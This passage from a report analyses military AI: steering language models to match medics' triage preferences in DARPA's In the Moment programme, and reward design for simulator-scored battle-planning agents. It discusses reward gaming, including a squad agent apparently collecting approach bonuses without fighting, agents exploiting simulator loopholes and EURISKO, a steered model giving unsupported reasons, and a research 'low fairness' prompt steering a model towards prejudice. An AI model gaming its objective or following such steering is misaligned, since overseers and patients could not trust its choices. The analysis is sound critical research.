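The researchers describe a medic by a few decision-maker attributes, measured tendencies in how a person decides. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) presents the evaluation team's results for four of them. Merit focus is the weight a medic gives to a patient's moral responsibility for what happened, and affiliation focus is the weight given to patients from the medic's own unit. Personal safety is how strongly medics prioritize their own safety when in danger. "Search or stay" is the preference for looking for more casualties over treating those already found.

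A medic answers written dilemmas whose options differ in how strongly they express an attribute. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, the attributes are features that researchers chose in advance, and the medic's profile serves as the weights on those features.

In one dilemma from the dataset published in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), the only emergency medical technician in a rural area is loading a patient into an ambulance after a shooting at a shop. The ambulance has room for one patient. The technician's partner reports an equally serious casualty inside the shop and says that, according to police, the first patient is an armed robber who shot the other, a clerk. The technician can leave with the first patient or unload him and take the clerk. The dataset labels the first choice as high in "continuing care", the tendency to stay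 with a patient already under treatment, and the second as low.

However, a technician who takes the clerk may not mind switching patients, or may think that the robber deserves to wait. The dataset has a separate attribute for the second reason, called moral desert, but this one answer fits both, which is a small case of the identifiability problem. A further dilemma in which both casualties are innocent customers would help tell the two reasons apart. Someone who stays with the first customer in that dilemma but unloads the robber in this one is probably responding to blame.

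The dataset has only 62 scenarios, written by cognitive scientists. Each scenario's author labeled it, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. Interviews with triage experts helped the team pick the attributes. The dataset is enough to test whether a model follows an instruction, but its labels record what researchers think an option expresses, not what medics did.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated that an accurate profile of a person needs 30 to 50 answers, more than they could easily collect. They used about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next, and smoothed the answers into a probability distribution. Smoothing produces a full curve from six answers, but it adds no information about how the medic would respond to a kind of dilemma that none of the six contained.

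### Steering a language model to the profile

Hu and colleagues steered their models with written instructions, one for the high end of each attribute and one for the low end. They collected five answers under the instruction they wanted the model to follow and five under the opposite one. Each answer in the first group counted as a vote for the option chosen, and each answer in the second group counted as a vote against it.

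An unsteered model gives the same answer whatever the target, so it matches the target about half the time. With steering, the match rate of the best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, rose from about 50 percent to 83 percent for high targets and 86 percent for low ones. Taking more answers under the desired instruction alone didn't help, so the improvement over a single steered answer came from the votes against.

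*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes Kitware's open-source software for comparing such decision-makers. In its demonstration, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The unsteered model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. When steered towards high moral desert, the same model treats the other person first, citing that person's greater moral merit.

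On the 62 scenarios, four steered language models scored between 66 and 75 percent. Kaleido, a model built to judge how actions relate to human values, scored 83 percent. Stronger models are now available and would probably follow the instructions better. The scores are also imprecise, since only three scenarios test adherence to protocol. Each has a high and a low target, so changing one of the six answers moves the adherence score by 17 points.

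In a later method by Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, the language model no longer makes the choice. It sees five similar examples with known scores, then rates every option from 0 to 1 on each attribute. A simple formula picks the option whose scores s lie closest to the person's profile t:

distance = √( (s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + … )

Suppose a medic's profile is 0.8 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation. Treating patient A first scores 0.9 and 0.5, and treating patient B first scores 0.4 and 0.2. Their distances from the profile are 0.32 and 0.40, so the system chooses to treat A first. An engineer can inspect the scores and tell whether a bad decision came from a misjudged option or the wrong profile. This is harder when a model answers directly. Adams and colleagues tested the method on general moral questions and chatbot replies, not on triage, although Kitware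 also used it in the programme.

The formula considers only the attributes in the profile, so if the chance of survival isn't one of them, it affects the choice only through its influence on the other scores. The formula can also exaggerate a preference. For example, a medic who favours merit in 60 percent of dilemmas might get a profile of 0.6. If every dilemma has one option that scores 1 for merit and another that scores 0, the first is always closer to 0.6, so the system favours merit every time.

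Cohn and colleagues measure how well a system matches a person with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Cohn and colleagues adopted distributions because single-number targets gave misleadingly mediocre scores even to systems they had built to match perfectly. But the measure compares only how often each kind of choice occurs and doesn't account for which choice was made for which patient. In a simplified version with two options, a medic might favour their own unit in 80 percent of dilemmas. A system that always favours the unit has a divergence of 0.11 from this medic, and one that tosses a coin has a divergence of 0.07. The coin-tossing system therefore counts as the better match, even though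 it would agree with the medic on half the patients and the other system would agree on 80 percent.

### How far medics trusted a matching system

In an early study of 32 participants (medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics), Cohn and colleagues found that alignment did not significantly predict trust, either for the priority given to saving the most lives or for the priority given to survivors' quality of life. They then shortened the scenarios, added a numerical estimate of how severe each patient's injuries were, and showed participants the options the system had rejected. After these changes, alignment predicted trust for the number of lives saved but not clearly for quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after the researchers rescored the same study with a new method. The changes were sensible, but the new scoring method still needs a fresh test because the researchers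 introduced it after a disappointing result.

McVay and colleagues report results for 64 military medical participants, out of 75 people recruited from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division. Most of the 75 were combat medics. After taking the attribute assessment, the participants saw decisions from a system set to the profile most like their own, one set to the least similar profile, and an unsteered baseline. They rated their trust in each.

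Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of .22 when the systems differed on one attribute and .23 when they differed on several. Squaring these correlations shows that alignment accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Including the least similar profile widened the range of alignment, which usually raises a correlation, so the link might be weaker among systems that medics would realistically choose between.

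The delegation result looks much stronger than the trust result. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. The two results are compatible because trust ratings vary partly with how generously each person rates everything. A direct comparison removes that variation, so a small but consistent preference is enough to determine most choices.

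However, participants could not reject both systems, so the 85 percent doesn't measure how many would delegate a real triage decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, cites evidence that people may be particularly reluctant to delegate morally consequential decisions. DARPA's 2022 plan also included decisions by a human triage professional as a control, but the 85 percent comes from a comparison with the baseline, so it doesn't show whether medics would prefer a matched algorithm to an ordinary colleague.

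### From the page to a headset to real casualties

Medics answering a written dilemma say what they would do, but they know every relevant fact and nobody's life depends on the answer. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) warns that stated preferences about delegation may not reflect the decisions people make in a changing situation. The same may be true of medics' stated preferences about patients.

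A virtual-reality exercise tests whether medics' answers on the written assessment predict their behaviour. Medics find the casualties, move between them and decide what to do without a list of options. According to McVay and colleagues, the assessment predicted the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and the urgency tags medics gave patients, as well as effects involving proximity and the appearance of a threat. This is the programme's best evidence on changed conditions because the exercise compares predictions with behaviour instead of asking medics for their opinions.

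McVay and colleagues do not report the sizes of these effects, and no published figures seem to be available. The sizes matter because, if all 64 participants took part, a correlation of only .25 would be statistically significant, yet the written answers would then account for only about 6 percent of the variation in behaviour.

Medics' choices in a headset also reflect both preference and skill. Kman, Panchal and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Accuracy*, found that first responders in one such simulator tagged 73 percent of patients accurately. A medic who treats a soldier from their own unit first may have misjudged the injuries, and an algorithm that ignored this possibility could wrongly learn that the medic favours their own unit. The check also covers only the medics' profiles, so it doesn't show what the algorithm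 would choose if it had to work from what a medic can see and hear.

*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran with DARPA's methods in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. Medics worked through scenarios on a desktop and then in virtual reality, and reviewed decisions from an AI that either matched or contradicted their attributes. They learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had judged was an AI. Dstl's account, published on 26 March 2026, gives no results. If the British medics also preferred AIs that matched their attributes, the link between alignment and delegation would seem less likely to be peculiar to the American sample.

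Fear, exhaustion, wrong information and the deaths of friends all affect a medic's decisions about real casualties. Suppose a medic's answers give a personal-safety score of 0.2, but under fire the medic behaves as if the score were 0.7. As with exercise records, it isn't obvious which number is the right objective. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many people want AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, which favours the calm answer. But if the calm answer is the standard, the medic's choices in the headset are no longer clear evidence for or against the written profile.

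Another reason personal safety is difficult to transfer to a machine is that a program on a tablet has no safety of its own. A score of 0.7 could mean that the program should keep the medic out of danger or that a medical robot should avoid damage to itself, but the medic's answers were not about robots or delegation.

### Why trust is weak evidence about combat

Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the evaluation as a test of how much alignment contributes to willingness to delegate. Trust ratings and forced choices suit that purpose, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the objective would remain valid in combat, because medics can trust a system that shares their mistakes.

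A system matched closely to the participants in the US Army's evacuation exercise would overuse aircraft as they did, and they might well trust it more for that reason. Medics' distrust is more informative than their trust, because experienced medics who object to a decision may have noticed something the designers missed.

A system can also match a medic's choices in written dilemmas for different reasons. Keswani and colleagues point out that many alignment methods assume people add up weighted factors, while people in interviews often describe rules with thresholds. For example, a medic might favour their own unit unless another patient is about to die. A system that always favours the unit would make the same choices as this medic if the dilemmas contain only moderate injuries, but it would choose differently in a battle with many critical injuries.

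A language model can choose the answer that matches the label and still give a reason that the scenario doesn't support. In another of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, six casualties arrive at a field hospital, where the medic has only an inexperienced assistant. The two can treat all six casualties together, giving each a moderate chance of survival. Alternatively, the medic can treat three alone, giving them a high chance, and leave the other three to the assistant, with a low chance. The dataset labels the second plan as high risk aversion. If the chances are 50, 80 and 20 percent, both plans save three patients on average, but the number of survivors varies less under the second plan (a variance of 0.96 against 1.5). A model steered towards high risk aversion chose the second plan, which the accuracy measure counts as correct, but it argued that treating everyone together would probably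 save fewer people, which the scenario does not say.

Whether to delegate should also depend on more than values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* presents a model in which a person should weigh an agent's values against its accuracy about the facts and the range of actions open to it. Delegating a specific task can then be the best choice even if the agent's values differ significantly from the person's. The written dilemmas mostly test values, because they give medics and algorithms the same reliable facts. In combat, a system whose priorities match a medic's but which misreads a failing pulse could do more harm than one with slightly different priorities and better perception. A forced choice based on written decisions could favour the worse system.

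A more relevant test would run the algorithm on the same virtual casualties as each medic, with the same incomplete information. Independent trauma specialists could then judge both sets of decisions without knowing which came from the algorithm. This wouldn't reproduce combat, but it could show whether the algorithm copies a medic's errors.

### The second phase and computer networks

DARPA originally planned to make the second phase harder by moving from triage in small units to mass-casualty triage. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a second phase that began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. The system has to weigh keeping information secret, keeping it correct and keeping services running. For instance, shutting down a hospital's server might stop a leak of patient records but leave doctors without those records during an operation.

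The second phase also raises the target for how often people prefer the aligned system to the baseline. The target rises from 60 to 85 percent, which is the figure the 64 participants reached in triage. Kitware describes the aim as "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which nobody reviews each decision. This makes it more dangerous to infer reliability from trust, because a person who delegated based on the system's earlier choices won't see the first bad one in time to stop it.

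Researchers could compare a system's choices with real incidents in cybersecurity long before they could in battlefield medicine, because attackers probe real networks every day and the logs often record what happened next. Kitware has so far described tests in simulated networks.

### Whose preferences count, and which ones the law allows

The programme starts from the fact that experts disagree, and civilian doctors do too. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* reports interviews in which physicians gave varying criteria for rapid triage. Some wanted to do the most good with limited resources, others stressed urgent need, and several thought no checklist could cover all of triage.

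In the Moment matches the system to the medic who delegates to it. This respects the medic's judgement, but a patient's treatment then depends on whose profile the system has loaded. Two aid stations with identical casualties could treat them in opposite orders. Dstl suggests that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners, which would be more consistent but would spread one person's biases to many more patients. Averaging the profiles, like pooling commanders' data, could produce a set of priorities that no medic holds.

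Patients have no say in these arrangements. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that a system matched to a medic with a strong quality-of-life focus might give lower priority to people with severe disabilities. Those patients could reasonably reject that preference even if every medic shared it. McVay and colleagues list support for patient advocates, including patients' own treatment priorities, as a possible future use, but a patient unconscious on a battlefield can't state them. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* also reports a worry about accountability, since many families want to know that a person responsible for a death feels regret or did their best.

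Some preferences also conflict with rules that medics must follow. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who among the wounded gets treatment first. An algorithm that faithfully copied a medic who treats their own unit before a more badly hurt enemy would therefore copy a violation. Hu and colleagues wrote a "low fairness" instruction, which tells the model to favour people from its own group and that its "reasoning should reflect your prejudices". They used it to test whether models could be steered and to generate votes against unfair options, and did not propose it for use in the field. But it shows that the method can make a model follow a prejudice as easily as a principle.

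The programme replies in part that it studies cases with no agreed right answer. In Dstl's example of affiliation focus, for instance, the patients have similar injuries, so they can't be ranked by urgency. This is a reasonable defence of that example, but not of the demonstration with the thief, where steering made the model pass over the more seriously injured patient.

DARPA also assigned one of the programme's four technical areas to provide legal, moral and ethical expertise. *SDMPH 10-year Anniversary Conference Modified Delphi Study*, a survey of expert agreement on disaster medicine, says that its findings will inform the programme's ethical and legal work. Cohn and colleagues argue that personal profiles should complement medical doctrine and never override it.

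A program could add such a limit to the distance formula by first removing every option that doctrine or law forbids, then matching the rest to the profile. Cohn and colleagues don't report testing this. In the thief's case, a rule that put urgency first would leave only one option, so the medic's views on merit would make no difference. Merit and affiliation could then decide only between patients whose needs seemed equal, and even that would depend on the system judging their injuries correctly.

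## Battle-planning tools scored by combat simulators

In the Moment's researchers had to ask medics what they preferred, but designers of battle-planning software can score plans with a combat simulator. The software simulates many courses of action, the candidate plans that a military staff compares before a commander chooses, and recommends the one with the best score. That score is the software's objective, and it can be wrong because the designers gave an outcome the wrong number of points or left it out, or because the simulator predicts outcomes badly.

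### A squad that scored well without fighting

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype for leaders of small US Army units, who may have only a few hours to turn an order into a plan. The leader marks a route and the expected enemy position in the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application that American forces use widely. AGAMOTTO copies this information into RIDE, a military simulator that runs on a commercial game engine, and can then simulate the leader's plan or let a learning agent search for a better one.

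Corbett tested the search on an attack by one squad of about ten soldiers against another of similar size. They fought without vehicles, artillery or aircraft in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the National Training Center. The agent earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and lost 5 if its own squad was destroyed. It earned 0.45 points for each enemy death and lost 0.5 for each death on its own side. It also gained 0.002 points for every decision that brought it closer to the enemy, and lost 0.0008 for moving away and 0.002 for hitting an obstacle. A run ended after 5,000 decisions if neither side had won.

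These numbers imply a judgement about acceptable losses. If both squads have ten soldiers, an agent that destroys the enemy squad but loses nine of its own soldiers earns 5 + 4.5 − 4.5, or 5 points, not counting movement. Turning back before the fight earns nothing, and few squad leaders would rank that below a victory with nine soldiers lost.

The agent never got far enough to face this choice. Corbett trained it in five ways, changing one setting at a time.

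| Training | Average reward | Enemy killed per run | Own losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring unfamiliar states | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter time horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual deaths | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only one version killed any enemies, and it ranked fourth by reward, behind three that killed none. Restoring its missing points for individual deaths would add only about 0.2 to its score.

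If the table counts individual soldiers, the high rewards must have come from the bonus for getting closer, the only remaining source of points. An agent that moved closer at all 5,000 decisions would collect 10 points, slightly more than the 9.5 for destroying ten enemy soldiers. The bonus depends only on the direction of each move, not its length, and the penalty for retreating is smaller than the reward for advancing. An agent that alternately stepped forward and back would therefore earn 3 points in a full run without ending up any closer.

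Discounting further reduced the value of a distant victory. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the 9.5 points for destroying the enemy are worth 0.17 to an agent 400 decisions away, while a steady stream of approach bonuses is worth up to 0.2.

Corbett's explanation is that the agent settled early on a locally good path and never found the best one. The published figures would also fit a squad that was still walking when the run ended, or one that moved back and forth near the enemy collecting bonuses. A plot of the squad's distance from the enemy over time would help to distinguish these explanations. A longer run might be enough if the squad was still walking, but if it was collecting bonuses, the reward would have to change. Potential-based shaping, described earlier in the report, would remove the gain from moving back and forth because each retreat would cancel the bonus from the previous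 advance.

Corbett instead proposes to start the search from the leader's own plan. One method only imitates that plan, and the other, which Corbett favours, combines imitation with the existing points. Starting from the plan could greatly reduce aimless searching. But if the approach bonus is at fault, the favoured method would still learn from it. Neither method had been tested when the paper appeared.

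All five versions of the prototype trained in less than four hours on a computer costing about $4,000 to $5,000, within the six-hour limit for a useful answer.

Corbett acknowledges that soldiers in RIDE's simulated village cannot take cover inside buildings, call for artillery or send a few people ahead to scout, and that they move in fixed formations. Corbett thinks the results may be shallow but are still useful for estimating movement times, the ranges at which fighting will start and likely casualties. The movement times seem the most reliable of these. The casualty estimates deserve much less trust, because cover from buildings can greatly affect who gets shot in a village.

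Another weakness is that the tool takes the enemy's position from the leader's order. A plan that is excellent against an enemy in the expected position can be disastrous if the enemy has moved two streets away. Corbett plans to study whether the tool saves leaders time and effort. He also suggests using RIDE to estimate casualties and mission success, but this would judge the plans with the same simulator that produced them.

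### What other planning tools count

Researchers on the German ReLeGSim project have struggled for longer to design a reward. ReLeGSim simulates a battalion attack in which one side must capture an area and the other must hold it. In *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2022) write that they need a strategy that could transfer to real life, even if it isn't the best one within the simulation. They warn that agents trained only to maximize a score tend to micromanage their units in ways that suit a game better than an army.

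In *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025), the first reward gave agents points for moving towards the target, capturing it and keeping units alive. To make agents follow a commander's plan, the designers then added points for staying near the assigned path and penalties for leaving it. The reward grew to more than 200 lines of code, its parts sometimes conflicted, and agents still pursued points at the expense of the plan. The designers eventually blocked every action that the plan did not allow and returned to a simpler reward.

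Hard limits work well for rules that have no exceptions. A commander who forbids entry to a town doesn't have to guess how many points to deduct for entering it. But hard limits also change what the simulator measures. If a company cannot leave its path to avoid an ambush, a plan that relies on officers using their initiative will score lower than it should.

ReLeGSim compares plans by success rate, losses and duration over many simulated battles. While a user is still drawing a plan, a second model estimates the simulator's results, which are themselves predictions of real combat. Möbius and colleagues argue that this approach is less biased than traditional methods that rely on expert judgement. It applies the same standard to every plan, but any bias in the simulator affects all of them.

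The project's use of doctrine raises a similar difficulty. *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Möbius, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) uses scripted agents that follow military tactics to guide the learner through the first three of 12 levels. The learner has to win 70 percent of its battles to advance. Guidance sped up learning, but too much of it lowered the win rate later. The scripts may have been too simple for harder battles, or some of their caution may guard against dangers that the simulator omits. The win rate in the simulator is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

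The US Army Research Laboratory used two simulators for the same brigade attack across a dry riverbed. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, first adapted the computer game StarCraft II. Their agent gained 10 points for crossing the riverbed and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for retreating and 10 for each of its own units destroyed. They estimated weapon damage and unit health, aiming to keep the fight challenging for both sides, so the simulated casualties partly reflect the balance the designers wanted.

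The second simulator, OpSim, is a military planning tool. The agent gained 1 point for each enemy unit destroyed and half a point for each one damaged, lost the same amounts for its own units, and received a small penalty for its distance from the goal. In 100 simulated battles, it lost an average of 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4, while a commander following doctrinal rules lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The agent did this by fighting only with its most lethal units and keeping vulnerable ones away. These tactics sound reasonable, but the comparison favours the agent because it had trained to maximize this score and the doctrinal commander had not.

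*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese tool, uses language models to write battle plans and a simulator to score them on mission success, cost and deviation from the intended trajectory. Mission success was 19.4 percent better than with plans from a single language-model step, and costs were 41.7 percent lower. The simulated opponent predicts where important units will go and reacts, which raised its average suppression rate by 31.8 percent over a rule-based opponent. This matters because a plan that beats a passive enemy may have little merit. But even with a stronger opponent, the scores still depend on the simulator's assumptions about movement and damage.

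These scores mostly measure losses, ground and time because simulators produce them as numbers. Möbius and colleagues include reducing collateral damage among the aims that military planning has to balance, but not among their three measures for comparing plans. AGAMOTTO's scoring does not include civilians, although the test takes place in a village. An engineer could add villagers to the simulator and a penalty for harming them. Political purpose and legitimacy (whether people accept the operation as justified) are much harder to add because they depend on how governments and populations react, often long after the battle.

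Goecks and colleagues describe COMPOEX, a DARPA programme of the late 2000s that linked models of political, economic and social effects to help leaders plan large campaigns. Including such effects is better in principle than valuing them at zero, but the models depend on assumptions about how a population will respond to an operation, and these are probably even harder to check than assumptions about gunfire.

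### How one loss figure reverses a recommendation

A Swedish tool shows how an error in the combat model can change the objective even when the designers have chosen the points carefully. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, place up to 16 defending platoons in 14 areas along the routes of an attacking battalion. Their program searches for the placement with the lowest value of

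X = enemy strength left + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

where a strength of 1 corresponds to a fully capable armoured battalion. The enemy strength left at the end is what could break through the defence. The weights make stopping it the first priority, preserving the defenders the second and destroying the attackers the third. In effect, the formula would accept the loss of up to 5.5 units of the defenders' strength to remove one unit of the enemy's.

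The losses come from tables used at the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. They depend on the ratio of forces and the type of fight. The simulation ignores terrain and weather. Some table entries, as printed in the paper, are strange. A force making a deliberate attack on a prepared defence loses 20 percent when outnumbered two to one, but 40 percent when the sides are equal. In a meeting engagement, where two moving forces run into each other, a side with three times the enemy's strength loses 10 percent, but a side with four times loses 50 percent.

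Suppose a defender has four units of strength and meets an enemy with one. Plan A sends three units and holds one in reserve, and plan B sends all four. The table gives enemy losses of 60 percent against three units and 85 percent against four. After one round of fighting, the scores are

A: 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.40

B: 0.15 + 0.2 × 2.00 − 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.465

A lower score is better, so the program would recommend plan A. But the figure of 50 percent looks like a misprint for 5, which is what the table gives the stronger side in two other kinds of four-to-one fight. If it is 5, the defender loses only 0.20 units under plan B and the score becomes

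B: 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.105

Changing one attrition figure has reversed the recommendation, and Plan B is now much better. The commander's priorities, the formula and the forces are the same.

After a battle, an analyst could distinguish this kind of error from reward misspecification by putting the real losses into the scoring formula. If the result was bad, a low score means that the formula was sound and the combat model was wrong, while a high score means that the formula is at fault. Before the battle, a commander sees only a high-scoring plan and cannot tell the two errors apart.

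### How well combat models fit real battles

Analysts have long complained that such figures rest on weak evidence. In a 1991 RAND white paper on what they called the "base of sand" problem, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal argued that the US Department of Defense was relying more and more on combat models without enough scientific knowledge of combat to support them. Better computers and graphics could make a model more impressive without making it more accurate. They wanted a research programme in military science that drew on history, exercises and experiments.

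The best-known combat equations are much older. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed his laws of attrition during the First World War. Analysts often write them in a general form:

Blue losses per day = a × Rᵖ × B^q

Red losses per day = b × Bᵖ × R^q

B and R are the sizes of the two forces, and a and b are the attrition coefficients, which measure how effectively each side inflicts losses. In the square law, p is 1 and q is 0, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. In the linear law, both are 1, which suits unaimed fire into an area because a larger force also presents more targets. In the logarithmic law, p is 0 and q is 1, so each side's losses depend only on its own size.

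The choice of law can greatly affect how a plan scores. Suppose 100 Blue soldiers can fight 100 equally effective Red soldiers in two separate groups of 50, one after the other. Under the square law, Blue wins both fights and about 71 of its soldiers survive. Under the linear law, the two sides wipe each other out. A tool will therefore score plans that catch the enemy divided much higher if it assumes the square law.

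Testing the laws requires daily records of strength and losses on both sides, which exist for few battles. Historians and analysts compiled such databases for the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and for the southern part of the Battle of Kursk in July 1943. Together the databases cover less than two months. Jerome Bracken reported in 1995 that the linear law fitted the first ten days of the Ardennes campaign. In 1998 Ronald Fricker used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

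In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted many versions of the equations to both battles. They found that the square, linear and logarithmic laws fitted about equally, but neither these nor any other version with constant attrition coefficients fitted particularly well. They also found that quite different combinations of exponents and coefficients gave similar errors, which explained why earlier studies had disagreed.

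This resembles the identifiability problem in reward learning, because laws that fit the same battle equally well can give different predictions for a plan that nobody tried in it. The result doesn't show that every combat simulator is unreliable, because the equations represent each army as a single number, while a program like RIDE follows individual soldiers. But a detailed model needs many more figures, such as how often a tired soldier hits a moving target or how long a squad stays behind a wall under fire, and a modeller has to choose values for them even without evidence.

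In the doctoral dissertation *War Machine Learning* (University of Turku), Vasankari (2026) concludes that a lack of high-fidelity simulators and operational data is making it harder to transfer military reinforcement learning to the real world.

### Checking a simulator against an exercise

In *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, tried to measure how much a simulator's realism matters to a planning tool. They used records of an exercise in which Dutch soldiers cleared the training village of Marnehuizen house by house. Lasers and sensors recorded the movements, shots and hits of 96 participants, including vehicles and the opposing force. The paper describes the exercise as lasting 20 hours, but gives the actual mission time as 9 hours in its results.

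The researchers then built a simple simulation of the same mission. They varied how far soldiers could see, how fast they moved and how likely their shots were to succeed, and treated each combination as a different simulator. They measured each simulator's fidelity by how closely its soldiers' paths matched the recorded ones in position and timing. They then used each simulator's data to train a separate basic planning aid, which predicted the remaining mission time from the number of houses already secured. They scored each aid by its average error at various points in the real exercise.

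Simulators with more realistic movement tended to produce better predictions. This held for every weighting of space against timing that Heslinga and colleagues tried, and the correlation was strongest when nearly all the weight was on space. But they describe the correlations as still quite low, and say it isn't yet clear whether they are high enough to help developers.

The method is useful because developers could reject a poor simulator before training a tool on it. But the evidence comes from one mission, which the researchers used both to choose the best weighting and to judge the predictions. The study also tested only mission time, and a simulator might accurately predict how long soldiers take to clear a street but not how many of them die. Even a perfect match would only show that the simulator reproduces a laser exercise, which has the distortions described earlier in the report.

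TNO studied the effect of varied, rather than realistic, training data in separate tasks. When researchers trained a program on simulated pictures of military vehicles, every kind of variation they added helped it recognize vehicles in real photographs, and adding a few real images improved it further. In sonar tests, classifiers did worst when their training data left out the underwater environment where they would be used. Similar variety could make a planning tool less dependent on one assumed enemy or rate of fire, but it would not add civilian harm to a score that omits it.

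### Programs that exploit the rules

An agent seeking high scores can also exploit mistakes that the designers never noticed. In an early experiment by Goecks and colleagues, the agent learned to send armoured vehicles across terrain that should have been impassable. The researchers add that such behaviour often goes undetected until someone carefully examines the finished policy.

The classic case is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. Lenat entered it in a national tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players designed a fleet on a fixed budget under long, complicated rules. EURISKO tested designs in simulated battles and changed the ones that did badly, while Lenat removed poor ideas between runs. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the result and the program with 40 percent.

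Their 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armed, and it won the tournament. One unusual design was so small and agile that opponents could hardly hit it. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a new fleet, which exploited a rule about overall fleet agility by destroying its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow down the others. The organizers said they would stop holding the tournament if Lenat won again, and he did not return.

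EURISKO's tactics were legitimate in the tournament because the rulebook defined winning. A combat simulator's rules only estimate how war works, so a navy that copied the 1982 tactic would sink its own ships, with their crews, to satisfy a formula.

Such searches can still be valuable. Some surprising plans will be real discoveries that officers missed out of habit, and Goecks and colleagues point out that an agent that finds a loophole also shows the designers what to repair. But a discovery and a loophole can have the same high score. Some loopholes are obvious, such as a tank driving up a cliff, but a plan that benefits from a wrong loss rate looks like an ordinary good plan.

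### Ranking plans without predicting the battle

Many users of combat models would say they don't need an accurate forecast, because a commander with three plans needs to know which is best, and a simulator can rank them correctly even if all its numbers are wrong. OpSim, for example, ranks plans by criteria such as casualties, ammunition and fuel.

This is a reasonable defence when the errors affect all the plans alike. Suppose an attack through a village would cause 10 casualties and one across open fields would cause 14. A simulator that overestimates all casualties by 50% predicts 15 and 21, and still recommends the village. A second simulator is accurate except that its soldiers can't take cover in houses, so it predicts 20 casualties in the village and 14 in the fields, and recommends the fields. The second simulator is less useful for choosing between the plans, even though one of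 its predictions is correct and both of the first simulator's are wrong.

A large search makes a wrong ranking more likely, as it does with a learned reward. The Swedish program assesses about 4,500 placements for ten platoons, so any placement that benefits from an error in the tables has a good chance of being ranked at the top.

Schubert and colleagues reduce this risk somewhat by grouping similar placements and showing the commander the best of each group. The grouping also indicates how fragile a recommendation is. In their program, seven platoons could stop the enemy's 16, but only two of the 51 groups of seven-platoon placements contained a winning one. With so few winning groups, small errors in the loss tables could easily turn success into failure. With ten platoons, more groups contained winning placements.

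Davis later promoted a broader remedy called exploratory analysis, in which analysts run a model under many combinations of uncertain assumptions. They look for a plan that does fairly well in most of them rather than the one that does best in a single case. In the invented meeting engagement, they would try loss rates between 5 and 50 percent and find that sending all four units is better when the rate is below about 42 percent. An officer may be able to judge whether losses that high are plausible without knowing the exact rate.

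The ranking defence could also be tested directly. Units in exercises could carry out several plans for the same mission, and researchers could compare the resulting ranking with the simulator's. The published tests of AGAMOTTO, ReLeGSim and the Swedish tool include no such comparison. Running one would be expensive, since each plan would need several attempts to separate its quality from luck, but it would require far fewer battles than training does. Staff would still have to judge the plans' civilian harm and political effects themselves, because a simulator cannot rank plans by outcomes it doesn't count.

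## Simulation-trained agents flying the X-62A fighter

Engineers can check a flight simulator by flying the aircraft, although they can rarely check a combat simulator against a war. Since 2022, the US Air Force has made such flights with the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 flown by AI agents, with safety pilots on board who can switch them off. These flights are the best-documented military case of agents moving from simulation to a real vehicle, with much faster manoeuvres than in the river trials. They have tested the simulators' physics well, but they have tested the enemy's behaviour very little and the agents' objectives hardly at all.

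### Virtual dogfights in 2020

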